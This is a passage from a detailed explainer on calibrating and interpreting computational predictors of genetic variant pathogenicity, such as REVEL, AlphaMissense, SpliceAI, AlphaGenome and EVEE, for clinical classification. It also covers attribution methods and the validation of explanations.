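A score with a likelihood ratio of 20 would earn 4 points on the old scale but only 2 on the new one. The new scale applies to PP3 and BP4, while the other codes in the girl's case keep the strengths experts agreed on.

### Thresholds for the whole genome

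To connect these likelihood ratios to scores, Pejaver and colleagues collected 11,834 missense variants that laboratories had already classified in ClinVar, from 1,914 genes. They removed variants that developers had used to train the predictors, where the training lists were available. For each score, they then counted the pathogenic and benign variants with similar scores, and corrected for pathogenic variants making up a much larger share of ClinVar than of the population. To be cautious, they set each threshold using the lower end of the margin of error.

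They compared only similar scores. If a laboratory instead took the average for all variants scoring above 0.7, the many pathogenic variants near 1 would raise the likelihood ratio for the whole group, and a variant at 0.71 would get more points than it should.

ClinGen adopted the resulting thresholds as recommendations. Those for REVEL and MutPred2 are:

| Code and strength | Points | REVEL score | MutPred2 score |
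|---|---|---|---|
| PP3, strong | 4 | 0.932 or more | 0.932 or more |
| PP3, moderate | 2 | 0.773 to just below 0.932 | 0.829 to just below 0.932 |
| PP3, supporting | 1 | 0.644 to just below 0.773 | 0.737 to just below 0.829 |
| Neither code | 0 | Between 0.290 and 0.644 | Between 0.391 and 0.737 |
| BP4, supporting | −1 | Above 0.183, up to 0.290 | Above 0.197, up to 0.391 |
| BP4, moderate | −2 | Above 0.016, up to 0.183 | Above 0.010, up to 0.197 |
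| BP4, strong | −4 | 0.016 or less | 0.010 or less |

The girl's score of 0.93 counts for 2 points. A score of 0.932 would have counted for 4, although nobody could give a biological reason for doubling the points.

The thresholds still worked when Pejaver and colleagues tested them on 9,114 variants added to ClinVar later. Some geneticists still worried that the new rules would assign strong evidence too often. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* examined the genomes of 300 people in rare disease research and found a median of one rare variant with strong PP3 evidence per person and a maximum of four, few enough for a scientist to review by hand.

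Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) extended the method to the predictors AlphaMissense, ESM1b and VARITY in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*. All three reached strong evidence for pathogenicity and moderate evidence for a benign effect, though sometimes for few variants. Pejaver writes in *Expanding and automating the calibration of computational tools for clinical variant classification* that the three were at best modestly better than the predictors ClinGen already recommended.

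AlphaMissense's developers also provide cut-offs, which a laboratory should not confuse with calibrated thresholds. Kurtovic-Kozaric, Delalic and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification*, applied the developers' cut-offs to 5,845 variants in 59 genes. They work for Genomenon, whose curators had classified the variants. Excluding the variants it labelled ambiguous, AlphaMissense labelled 92% of the pathogenic variants and 22% of the benign ones as pathogenic. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.92 / 0.22 = 4.2, which is worth 1 point on either scale. Still, adding AlphaMissense moved 56 of 1,141 VUS with no previous computational evidence to likely pathogenic.

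Pejaver and colleagues want a laboratory to choose one predictor before it sees any scores. A laboratory that instead picked the highest of several scores would overstate the evidence. Suppose ten predictors each gave a falsely high score to 2% of benign variants. If their errors were independent, 18% of benign variants would get a high score from at least one predictor. Real predictors share many of their errors, so the figure would be lower, but it would still exceed 2%.

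### The same score in different genes

Using genome-wide thresholds assumes that a REVEL score of 0.80 means the same thing in every gene. Chen, Fayer and colleagues tested this assumption in a 2026 preprint, *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, and found large differences between genes.

The priors differ between genes. Chen and colleagues estimated them for 648 genes, with values from nearly 0% to 32% and a median of 5%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 33.5 raises a prior of 1% to about 25% and a prior of 32% to about 94%.

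REVEL scores also differ between genes. Harmful variants in *MSH2* cause Lynch syndrome, an inherited risk of bowel and other cancers. Tejura, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* that REVEL scores are higher overall in this gene, so the genome-wide thresholds award points for pathogenicity to some harmless variants. Chen and colleagues tested the genome-wide thresholds and thresholds fitted to *MSH2* on control variants, whose classification is already known. The genome-wide thresholds gave evidence in the right direction for 53% of the *MSH2* controls, compared with 93% for the fitted thresholds. The remaining controls received no points or points in the wrong direction.

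A doctor or laboratory director can't detect this error from the score. A draft report would list "REVEL 0.80, PP3, moderate" for an *MSH2* variant exactly as it would for a variant in a gene where 2 points are correct. REVEL has worked as designed, the threshold is the recommended one, and the arithmetic is right. A list of the inputs that most influenced the score would also look normal. The error comes from how REVEL scores relate to disease in *MSH2*, so a reviewer can find it only by looking at other *MSH2* variants whose effects are known.

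The figure of 93% is probably somewhat too high, because Chen and colleagues fitted the *MSH2* thresholds to the same kind of ClinVar variants they then used to count correct results, though they used resampling to keep the thresholds cautious. Tejura and colleagues, some of whom belong to the same group, looked for supporting evidence in All of Us, a large American research database with health records. People with *MSH2* variants that had received benign evidence should have no extra risk of cancer, or an odds ratio of 1. The odds ratio was 0.98 with the gene-specific thresholds and 1.61 with the genome-wide thresholds. But the second estimate could be anywhere from 0.69 to 3.78, a range that includes 1, so this comparison alone does not show that the genome-wide thresholds fail.

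Chen and colleagues fitted thresholds to a gene only if it had at least 50 classified variants, or more if nearly all of them were of one kind. They tried 11 statistical methods on simulated scores for which they knew the true probabilities, and rejected methods that often gave too much evidence. They obtained thresholds for 132 genes with at least one of the three predictors. With REVEL, the gain in correct evidence outweighed any increase in false evidence in 96 of 101 genes. They also used a stricter test of whether each group of scores had the likelihood ratio that its points imply. On this test, the gene-specific thresholds did better in 65 genes and the genome-wide ones in 26. For AlphaMissense, the counts were 47 and 34, a difference that could be due to chance.

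The 132 genes are only 3.1% of known disease genes, although they include many that laboratories test often. A gene that is a rare cause of childhood epilepsy will usually have too few classified variants. For 2,637 other genes, Chen and colleagues pooled variants across genes by grouping protein domains (parts of a protein with their own structure) in which a predictor gives a similar spread of scores. One protein can contain domains from several groups, so the same score can receive different points in different parts of the protein. In *COL12A1*, for example, REVEL scores are mostly high in the collagen domains and mostly low in the fibronectin domains.

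With REVEL, the domain thresholds raised the share of benign variants given benign evidence by 8.5 percentage points. But the share of pathogenic variants given evidence for pathogenicity fell by 11.4 points, and the share wrongly given benign evidence rose by 3.2 points. For a child with an undiagnosed disease, the changes for pathogenic variants could mean a missed diagnosis.

The All of Us data also provide a partial check on these thresholds. If the points are right, people whose variants have more points should be ill more often. For *PTEN*, a cancer-risk gene, AlphaMissense with domain thresholds showed this pattern, with odds ratios of 2.2 for variants with at least 2 points, 3.1 for at least 3 and 5.3 for at least 4. Under genome-wide thresholds, the odds ratio stayed at about 2.3 to 2.4 regardless of the number of points. But *PTEN* was the clearest case, and most other genes showed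 no consistent trend.

### Circular tests

Calibration depends on variants whose effects are known, and it goes wrong if those variants aren't independent of the predictor. This can happen in three ways. A developer may test a predictor on variants used to train it. The predictor may have been trained on other variants in the same gene and learned that they are usually harmful, which helps it in the test but not with a harmless variant in that gene. Or a laboratory may have used the predictor's score to classify a variant and then submitted the classification to ClinVar, where researchers in the next study count it as an independent success for the predictor.

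Pejaver and colleagues could remove training variants, but this does not solve the third problem. In *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*, Kayaalp, Çil and colleagues (2025) measured how much results depend on the test data. They compared 47 predictors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful variant scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On ClinVar variants, the best predictors trained on clinical classifications reached 0.98 to 0.99. On variants tested in experiments for their effect on the protein, the best existing predictor reached only 0.87.

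Circularity may explain part of this gap, but the two tests also measure different things. A variant can damage a protein without causing disease, so a disease predictor's scores need not match the results of an experiment on proteins.

Kayaalp and colleagues then trained their own predictor, FuncVEP, on experimental results alone. Its best version reached 0.993 on the clinical data. They stress that this version was not trained on clinical data, but it takes the scores of clinically trained predictors as inputs, so it benefits from clinical classifications indirectly. They left out those scores for variants that the older predictors had been trained on, which removes the most direct form of circularity. A version that used no other predictor's scores reached 0.948.

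The results were much worse for cases like the girl's. Kayaalp and colleagues also tested the predictors on new missense variants in children with neurodevelopmental disorders and in unaffected children. The leading predictors, including AlphaMissense, had an AUC of only about 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The true figure is probably higher, because the test treated every new variant in an affected child as the cause of the disorder, and many surely weren't. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an AUC of 0.99 on ClinVar would hold in a clinic for children with seizures.

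Chen and colleagues found a way to reduce the third kind of circularity. ClinGen's expert panels record each piece of evidence behind a classification, so Chen and colleagues could remove the prediction and see which category the other evidence supported. In 16 genes with enough variants for this test, the gene-specific REVEL evidence agreed with the other evidence for 83% to 100% of variants, depending on the gene. It did at least as well as the genome-wide thresholds in 12 of the 16 genes. In a related test on 787 variants from 23 genes, they replaced the panels' computational evidence with their own. The number of VUS fell from 135 to 103, and no variant moved between the benign and pathogenic sides.

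### Evidence counted twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence adds new information. If a laboratory counts one moderate piece of evidence twice under different codes, the likelihood ratio on the newer scale becomes 5.79 × 5.79 = 33.5, the same as for strong evidence. The second count raises the probability of pathogenicity from 21% to 61% without any new evidence.

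This can easily happen with PM1, the code for a variant in a mutational hot spot or an important part of the protein. Such places tend to be the same in many species, and predictors use that similarity too. PM1 at moderate strength and PP3 at strong would give 6 points, enough for likely pathogenic, even if both came mostly from this similarity. Pejaver and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 4 points for the two codes together. They chose the limit by judgement and say further studies will have to show how much the codes overlap.

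Population frequency can also be counted twice. PM2 gives the girl's variant a point for its absence from gnomAD, and the score from a predictor that used frequency as an input would partly repeat that point. REVEL does not use frequency directly. AlphaMissense doesn't take it as an input either, but its developers used human frequencies as a rough guide to which variants are harmful, so Kayaalp and colleagues see a lower but still meaningful risk of double counting.

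The use of frequency also creates a problem with ancestry. If few studies have sequenced the patient's population, a harmless variant can look rare and get a PM2 point it does not deserve, and a predictor tuned on the same data may score it too high. The Pejaver and Chen calibrations divide variants by score, gene or domain, not by ancestry, so they do not show how much PP3 overstates or understates the evidence for a patient from a poorly studied population. Experiments on the protein itself avoid this problem because their results do not depend on who carries the variant.

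### Whether a calibrated score needs an explanation

One can argue that a calibrated score needs no explanation. Bayes' rule uses only the score's likelihood ratio, so two scores with the same ratio deserve the same points, even if one comes from a short formula and the other from a large neural network. A laboratory can also test the ratio on new variants, which is much easier than testing whether an explanation of a network's output is faithful. And PP3 can contribute at most 4 points, so a wrong score can't by itself get a variant classified as likely pathogenic.

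In 40 genes with good data, Tejura and colleagues combined calibrated predictions with laboratory measurements of variant effects and could reclassify 75% of 16,115 VUS. Their classifications contradicted ClinVar's for fewer than 1% of the variants with a known classification.

The main objection is that calibration holds for a group of variants, but the laboratory has to classify a single variant. Suppose 1,000 variants have the same score and 210 of them are pathogenic. A probability of 21% is then calibrated for the group. But if half the variants are in genes where 38% are pathogenic and the other half are in genes where 4% are, 21% is too low for the first half and too high for the second.

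This can happen even within one gene. In *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants*, Ramadane-Morchadi, Rotenberg and colleagues (2025) used experimental results for 1,519 variants in two domains of the cancer-risk gene *BRCA1* to see which ones damage the protein. Across both domains, an AlphaMissense score of 0.65 or less reduced the odds of damage by a factor of about 7.5, which is at least moderate evidence for a benign effect. When they divided the variants by position, low scores provided such evidence only for amino acids buried or partly buried inside the protein. Applying the combined result to a surface variant would therefore add benign points that its score doesn't support. The final classification might still be right, because most surface variants are harmless anyway.

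A laboratory can choose a narrower group, but narrow groups contain few known variants. If seven of the ten known variants in a group are pathogenic, the true share could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. The girl's variant belongs to several groups: variants with a REVEL score near 0.93, variants in her gene, variants in one domain, and new variants in children with seizures. Nobody can calculate a reliable frequency for variants that match hers in all these respects.

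The objection is sound, but it is a weaker argument for explanations than it might seem. The *BRCA1* scientist needs to know whether the amino acid is buried, and she can check that in a model of the protein's structure without knowing how AlphaMissense computed its score. An explanation could still help if it drew her attention to a fact she had overlooked. For example, it might attribute a high score to a part of the protein that is missing from the version made in the brain. She would then have a reason to doubt the score, but the evidence would come from data on brain tissue rather than from the explanation.

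Calibration is therefore the better way to decide how many points a score gets. To check whether the thresholds suit a gene, a scientist can see if a ClinGen expert panel has set special rules for it, or use PredictMD, a public website where Chen and colleagues show their thresholds beside the scores of known variants. If many benign variants in the gene score above 0.9, she should not give the girl's variant 2 points for scoring 0.93. If the gene has only six classified variants, she can't make that comparison, and the 2 points that move the girl's variant from uncertain to likely pathogenic depend on how REVEL performs in other genes.

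## Methods that explain a predicted variant effect

Calibration gives the girl's effect score a weight in points but doesn't show how the variant might do harm. Developers have tried several ways to explain this. Attribution methods measure how much each part of the input influenced the score. Some predictors instead forecast a specific biological effect, such as a lost splice site, that a laboratory can look for in the patient's cells. More recently, researchers have looked for recognisable biology in the numbers inside a network.

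### Changing one base at a time

In silico mutagenesis is an experiment on the model. A program takes a stretch of DNA, changes one base, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. It repeats this for every possible single-letter change. If f is the model's output and x is the sequence, the effect of putting base b at position i is

effect(i, b) = f(x with b at position i) − f(x)

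The patient's variant is one entry in the resulting list, and the other entries show whether neighbouring changes would have a similar effect. The reviewer usually sees the sequence as a row of letters, with taller letters where a change alters the output more. If six tall letters in a row match a protein's known binding site, the variant may disrupt that protein's binding.

Computing time depends on the number of runs. A stretch of 200 bases has 600 possible single-letter changes, so it needs 601 runs, including one for the original sequence. This matters for a large model such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, which takes in a million bases at once and predicts thousands of measurements of gene activity, according to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*. After an 80-fold speed-up, one variant takes less than a second on a single high-end processor (Pplware's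 *Como a nova IA da Google DeepMind promete acelerar diagnósticos*). At one second per run, testing every change in 200 bases would take ten minutes, and testing every change in the full million would take about five weeks.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Integrated gradients is usually much cheaper for long sequences. A network receives each base as four numbers, with 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the other three. The method starts from a neutral baseline x′, such as all zeros, and moves in small steps to the real sequence x. At each step it measures how steeply the output rises with each input:

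IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real sequence. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in output between the real sequence and the baseline. A computer approximates the integral with perhaps 50 steps, however long the sequence is. The reviewer again sees a row of letters of different heights.

The result depends on the baseline, and the steps in between are sequences that can't exist, such as one with half a G at one position. If a developer uses the reference sequence as the baseline and the patient's sequence as the input, the map shows nothing new, because it attributes the whole effect to the one base where they differ. The developer can instead make one map for each sequence, using the same neutral baseline, and compare them.

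DeepLIFT also compares the real input with a baseline, but without the steps in between. It runs the network on both and records how much the activity of each unit differs. Then it works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's difference among the units that feed into it. If a unit's total input rises by 2 and its output rises by 1, DeepLIFT credits each increase of 1 in the input with an increase of 0.5 in the output. This takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass. The reviewer sees the same kind of map as with integrated gradients. DeepLIFT needs a rule for every kind of operation in the network, and its original rules don't cover some operations in newer networks.

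Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payment among players. They suit models that combine a few named inputs. Suppose a predictor uses two features, conservation and a splicing prediction, and gives these scores for one variant:

| Features the model can use | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Conservation only | 0.30 |
| Splicing only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 |

If we add conservation first, it raises the score by 0.20, and splicing then adds 0.60. If we add splicing first, it raises the score by 0.40, and conservation then adds another 0.40. Each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders, which is 0.30 for conservation and 0.50 for splicing. These values sum to 0.80, the full rise in the score from 0.10 to 0.90. A reviewer would typically see the two values as bars.

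Scoring every combination of features takes four scores for two features but 262,144 for 18, so programs often approximate. The best-known version is SHAP, which *XAI in Genomics with LLM Generated Explanations in Oncology* (Bichindaritz, Saleem and Kotula) lists among the post-hoc methods.

A program normally removes a feature by substituting values from other variants. This can create combinations that no real variant has, such as a position that is highly conserved by one measure and freely varying by another. The program can also divide importance between two features that measure the same property, so that each looks less important than the property itself.

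The credit can mislead a reviewer in another way. Suppose a model has correctly learned that a protein switches on a gene by binding to either of two sites. A different gene switches on only when the protein binds to both of its sites. The predicted activity is 1 when either gene is on and 0 when it is off.

| | Either site is enough | Both sites are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Activity with two sites, one site or none | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
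| In silico mutagenesis: change when one site is lost | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or Shapley values: credit for each site | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The integrated gradients and DeepLIFT values here are for a model that adds up the two sites and applies a simple cut-off. Both methods give each site a credit of 0.5 in both genes, although losing one site is harmless in the first gene and switches off the second. In silico mutagenesis captures this difference because it tests what happens when a patient loses one site. For a single variant, that measured change is more useful than a share of the credit, but a reviewer who used mutagenesis alone on the first gene might conclude that neither site matters.

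### Predictions that an RNA test can check

When a cell splices the RNA copy of a gene, it cuts out stretches called introns and joins the remaining pieces, the exons. An intron begins at a donor site and ends at an acceptor site. SpliceAI takes the DNA around a variant, once with the reference base and once with the patient's, and estimates how likely each nearby position is to be a donor or an acceptor. It reports four scores from 0 to 1, which give the largest changes for donor gain, donor loss, acceptor gain and acceptor loss, along with the position of each change. Laboratories can look up precomputed scores for many variants, so this takes little work.

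A laboratory can test such a prediction on the patient's RNA. *Congenital pulmonary airway malformation associated with a germline DICER1 splicing variant* reports a patient whose variant had a SpliceAI loss score of 0.89 at a donor site. An online tool predicted that her cells would skip all 156 bases of exon 22. The researchers converted RNA from her and her family into DNA, copied the stretch around the exon and measured its length. Her unaffected mother and sister had only the normal product of about 380 bases. The patient and her father also had one of about 220, close to the 224 expected if the exon is missing. But length alone doesn't prove which bases are missing, and the sequencing that could have identified them failed because the samples had degraded in storage.

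An attribution such as "conservation: 0.30" implies no prediction of this kind, because the patient's blood would be the same if the true figure were 0.10.

*Variant-specific RNA testing resolves variants of uncertain significance in exome testing* (O'Neill, VanNoy and colleagues, 2026) compares SpliceAI's predictions for variants in four genes with RNA results, given as the share of RNA reads with abnormal splicing.

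| Gene and number of copies with the variant | SpliceAI's prediction | Abnormal RNA in the patient | Abnormal RNA in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ATP6V0A2*, two | Donor loss, 0.53 | About 99% | 3% to 5% |
| *SLC20A2*, one | Acceptor loss, 0.54 | About 50% | 16% to 29% |
| *CSF1R*, one | No effect, 0.01 | About 59% | None |
| *COL1A1*, one | New acceptor, 0.84 | About 18% | None |

The *COL1A1* prediction was precise. SpliceAI placed the new acceptor at a particular AG in the variant's inserted bases, and the extra RNA began immediately after it. This variant had the highest score but the smallest effect. The score reflects the predicted likelihood that a site will change, not how much of the RNA will be abnormal.

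SpliceAI missed the *CSF1R* effect altogether. The laboratory, Ambry Genetics, tested the variant anyway because other variants at the same donor site were known to cause the disease by disrupting splicing. After the RNA tests, Ambry reclassified all four variants from uncertain to likely pathogenic. Ambry sells genetic tests and selected these cases, so the cases don't show how often SpliceAI is right.

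In *RNA Panel Sequencing Is an Effective Tool to Help Classify Splice Variants*, 11 of the 12 variants with a SpliceAI score above 0.5 disturbed splicing, compared with 2 of the 32 that scored below 0.2. *Role of Splicing Regulatory Elements and In Silico Tools Usage* used a cut-off of only 0.05 for variants in genes linked to inherited cancer. Only 5 of the 13 variants above the cut-off disturbed splicing, but none of the 14 variants that the researchers had expected to be harmless did. A low cut-off therefore finds more real effects but also leads to more wasted tests.

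How often RNA testing confirms a predicted splicing effect also depends on the type of effect. Drost, Dekker and colleagues (2025), in *Routine RNA-based analysis of potential splicing variants facilitates genomic diagnostics*, tested 202 suspected splice variants at a diagnostic laboratory in Rotterdam and found abnormal splicing in 128 (63%). The laboratory had selected most of the variants for testing with four older prediction programs. RNA testing confirmed an effect for 32 of 33 variants predicted to cause the complete loss of a splice site, but for 32 of 68 predicted to create a possible new site. Of the 177 variants that started as VUS, 85 became likely pathogenic or pathogenic, and 11 became likely benign or benign.

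In Rotterdam, RNA test results took two weeks to four months. The gene also has to be active in a tissue the laboratory can obtain, usually blood or skin. A gene behind a child's seizures may be active mainly in the brain, in which case a blood test can't check the prediction.

Cells also tend to destroy faulty RNA, so a harmful variant can leave little trace of its effect. The Rotterdam laboratory can grow skin cells with a chemical that blocks this destruction. In 15 of 23 cases where the laboratory could have expected the destruction, the faulty RNA was scarcer in untreated cells than in treated ones. A normal result from untreated cells is therefore weaker evidence that a variant is harmless than it seems.

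Even a clear abnormal result doesn't settle the classification, because skipping an exon or retaining part of an intron can be harmless, as O'Neill and colleagues warn.

### AlphaGenome in research and in the clinic

AlphaGenome makes testable predictions about much more than splicing. For example, it can predict that a variant reduces a gene's activity in one cell type or weakens a protein's binding. On 8 September 2026, Google DeepMind released a public database of such predictions. *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) describes the database, which extends in silico mutagenesis to all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome. At one second per change, computing the predictions would take a single processor about 285 years.

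The database has about 27,000 predictions for an average variant, too many for a person to read. To condense them, Switzerland Omics uses a second model that combines ten summaries of AlphaGenome's predictions with eight other inputs, including the AlphaMissense score and two measures of conservation, and produces one score for each variant (Switzerland Omics, 2026). A reviewer can then see SHAP values that divide this score among the inputs.

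Like a REVEL score, this score only ranks variants. A value of 20 puts a variant in the top 1% of all possible single-letter changes. The developers trained the model to separate rare variants from more common ones, assuming that harmful variants tend to stay rare. The score therefore partly repeats the evidence behind PM2, the code for absence from gnomAD.

Researchers used the score to search for overlooked variants in unsolved cases of rare disease, and found one in *DNM1*, a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. The score was based on a prediction that the variant creates a new splice site and lengthens the protein. To test such predictions, the researchers made 796 variants in a stretch of 265 bases and measured splicing in five cell lines. On a scale where 1 is perfect, AlphaGenome's splicing prediction scored 0.943, barely above the much smaller SpliceAI at 0.940 and a third program,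 Pangolin, at 0.939.

The SHAP value for splicing also scored 0.943. It did so well because the splicing input is itself a prediction of something a laboratory can measure. The same test could not be used to check a SHAP value for conservation.

Pplware reports that in a test on solved rare-disease cases, the condensed score ranked the responsible variant among the top 50 in 29.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for CADD. This is a large improvement, but the responsible variant was still outside the top 50 in about 70% of cases. Switzerland Omics would like to see a larger test on variants of uncertain significance, in which researchers choose the variants and record the predictions before doing the experiments.

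Google DeepMind states that AlphaGenome has not been validated or approved for any clinical purpose. Randolph and Hall report in *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* that the company's head of genomics presents the database as a starting point.

### Reading the numbers inside a network

Attribution methods relate a network's output to its input. Other methods examine the embedding, the list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a network uses to represent each part of the input. Nobody can read an embedding directly, because the properties have no labels and a single number may reflect several properties at once (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026, *AI for Biologists*).

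A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these properties. It is a small second network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a much larger number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *PairSAE* (2026), a paper on protein models, gives the usual form:

h = σ(E x + b_enc)

x̂ = D h + b_dec

Here x is the embedding, h holds the features, and x̂ is the approximate embedding rebuilt from them. E and D are tables of weights, b_enc and b_dec are fixed adjustments, and σ typically turns negative values into zero. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most of the features at zero. For example, the autoencoder might turn an embedding of 4,000 numbers into 30,000 features, with about 60 nonzero at any one position.

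The features have no names at first, so researchers compare them with known biology. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) did this for a model trained on the human reference genome. The researchers marked every base on chromosome 14 that lies in a known binding site and checked which features were active there.

The match between a feature and its label can be loose. Suppose a feature is active at 1,000 bases, 600 of which lie in known binding sites, and known binding sites cover 2,000 bases in total. The feature then has a precision of 60%, a recall of 30% and an F1 of 0.4. It may be the best match among thousands of features, but a reviewer who assumes it always marks a binding site will be wrong at 40% of the bases where it is active, unless some of those bases lie in undiscovered sites.

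For a patient's variant, the reviewer would see which features are active with the reference base and which with the variant. *Evo 2 Predicts Cardiomyopathy-Associated Variants and Elucidates Their Underlying Mechanisms* identifies features in the DNA model Evo 2 that match parts of heart muscle proteins, and reports that these features detected variants known to disrupt those parts. Most of the work comes at the beginning, when developers collect embeddings from a large number of sequences and train the autoencoder. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library that includes this method for DNA models, describes it as an initial step, not a fully validated discovery tool.

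A probe works in the opposite direction, because its developers choose the property first. They take embeddings from places where they know the answer, such as real splice sites and ordinary DNA, and train a simple model to tell them apart. The large network stays unchanged, so training the probe takes little compute. The reviewer sees a named property with a probability, which is much easier to read than a numbered feature. However, a probe can only detect properties that somebody has thought to label. A successful probe also shows only that the embedding contains the information, not that the network uses it to produce its output.

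### EVEE, from an embedding to a paragraph

The Evo Variant Effect Explorer (EVEE) combines probes with a written explanation. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, developed it with the Mayo Clinic and released it with a preprint in April 2026. Its website covers the 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, about 2 million of which are of uncertain significance. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes how EVEE produces the explanations.

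First, Evo 2 converts the reference sequence and the sequence with the variant into embeddings. Evo 2 is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the genomes of many species, but not on human genetic variation.

Next, a probe estimates whether the variant is pathogenic from the difference between the two embeddings. It records which features occur together, which averaging over the sequence would lose. The probe reached an AUC of 0.997 on about 839,000 single-letter variants in ClinVar and 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, although its training included no insertions or deletions of this kind.

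These figures need some caution because ClinVar labels are circular and the test mixes very different kinds of variants. Many harmless variants change no amino acid, while many pathogenic ones cut the protein short, and a model can separate those two groups with little information about the genes involved. This makes the overall figure a poor guide to performance on missense variants like the girl's. However, the preprint *EVEE* reports that the probe beats other predictors within the different types of single-letter variant, and that it also works on laboratory measurements for four genes, including *BRCA1* and *TP53*. A laboratory would still have to calibrate the score before awarding points for it.

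In the third step, other probes look for known biological features, such as splice sites, protein domains and regulatory elements. Goodfire trained them on reference sequences. It then applies them to both versions of the patient's sequence and records the differences as a disruption profile. An invented profile might include these lines:

| Feature | Reference | Variant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
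| Donor splice site | 0.96 | 0.11 | −0.85 |
| Protein domain | 0.91 | 0.90 | −0.01 |
| Regulatory element | 0.08 | 0.09 | +0.01 |

The real profiles in the public dataset, *EVEE* (2026), have roughly 4,900 additional values for each variant, including scores from other predictors. With so many values, some will stand out by chance. If each of them passed a warning level in 1% of harmless variants, a harmless variant would have 49 warnings on average, and a writer looking for a mechanism would nearly always find values that seemed to support one.

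The profile also does not show how the pathogenicity score was produced, because the pathogenicity probe and the feature probes run in parallel on the same embeddings. A variant can have a high score and a large splice-site change in its profile even if the pathogenicity probe relied on something else. Only a test of faithfulness could show whether it did.

Finally, a language model turns the profile, the score and information about the gene into a short text. Goodfire's example, for a variant in *BRCA1*, came from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

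Goodfire evaluated the texts on 154 ClinVar variants with well-reviewed classifications. A language model also graded the texts on how well they covered the mechanism, how accurate their biology was and how specific they were. They averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for texts based only on the variant's basic description. The difference suggests that the disruption profiles improved the texts, because the writing model could draw on its general knowledge in both cases.

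But a grader may also reward a text for being detailed, and the disruption profiles supply plenty of detail. A reader can't tell from the average of 3.8 how many of the 154 texts were seriously wrong. The variants were also well studied, whereas a doctor would most want an explanation for an uncertain variant, where neither the writer nor the grader could draw on published studies of it.

Goodfire reports no test with clinicians, so it is unknown whether reading these texts helps doctors judge variants better, or whether a fluent text makes them trust a wrong score. Goodfire wants experts to review the texts and treat them as hypotheses.

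A language model can also draw conclusions that the evidence it receives does not support. Cai and colleagues describe a program that used AlphaGenome to interpret a variant linked to cholesterol. The program correctly named *SORT1* as the responsible gene, but it cited AlphaGenome's score as support even though AlphaGenome had scored two neighbouring genes higher. It also reported that the variant reduces the activity of *SORT1*, while experiments show an increase. A reader who checked only the gene would have missed both problems.

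EVEE makes this kind of error easier to catch because it shows the profile next to the text. A scientist can see whether a claim about a lost splice site matches a large change in the profile, and she may then be able to test the claim on RNA. If the text attributes the harm to a slightly altered protein domain, she would need an experiment on the protein, which few diagnostic laboratories can do.

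### What reaches clinicians

Clinical laboratories already use predictions of splicing effects. In Rotterdam, laboratory specialists identified 176 of the 202 variants using Alamut Visual Plus, a commercial program that displays the scores of the four older splice predictors. A clinical geneticist then requested the RNA test, discussed the result with a wider team and explained it to the patient. At Ambry Genetics, staff use splicing predictions to help choose variants for RNA testing. In both laboratories, the clinician can get an RNA test result as well as a score.

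Attribution maps and sparse autoencoders still seem to be used mostly in research. Bichindaritz and colleagues reviewed explainable AI in genomics and found that studies mainly use feature importance to discover biomarkers, such as genes whose activity is associated with a disease. Biomarker discovery looks for patterns across groups of patients, so it doesn't explain an individual child's result.

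Clinicians can nevertheless read some of the newer explanations without going through a laboratory, because EVEE and the AlphaGenome database are public websites. The girl's paediatrician could look up the variant from the report in the AlphaGenome database and read its SHAP values. EVEE might not include it, since the variant is new in the girl and EVEE covers only variants in ClinVar. If either site suggests a splicing effect, the paediatrician can ask the laboratory whether the gene is active in blood and whether an RNA test is possible.

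## Why a convincing explanation can leave an error undetected

Suppose the girl's paediatrician looks up the variant online and finds that the SHAP values attribute most of its score to conservation. This fits what she knows about genetics, so she may trust the score more. Her extra trust is justified only if wrong scores usually come with explanations that look wrong to her, which researchers have seldom tested.

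### A survey of 3,575 papers

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) surveyed 3,575 papers on explainable machine learning in genomics from 2010 to 2025. They used a language model to record how each paper's researchers had tested their explanations. One of the three checked 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with the language model 98% of the time.

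In 86% of the papers, the researchers used only one explanation method, so they could not know whether another would have given a different answer. In nearly half, they relied on looking at the explanations and judging whether they made sense. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, included laboratory tests of the explanations. Most papers gave one to three examples in which the explanation matched known biology, typically without stating how many others the researchers had examined.

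A few good examples are weak evidence that an explanation method is reliable. If a method gives the right explanation for one sequence in five, a researcher who looks at 15 sequences will find three successes on average, which is enough to fill a figure in a paper.

The search also picked up any abstract that mentioned genomics, machine learning and a term such as "feature importance", so explanation may have been a side issue in some of these papers.

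### Five methods on the same predictions

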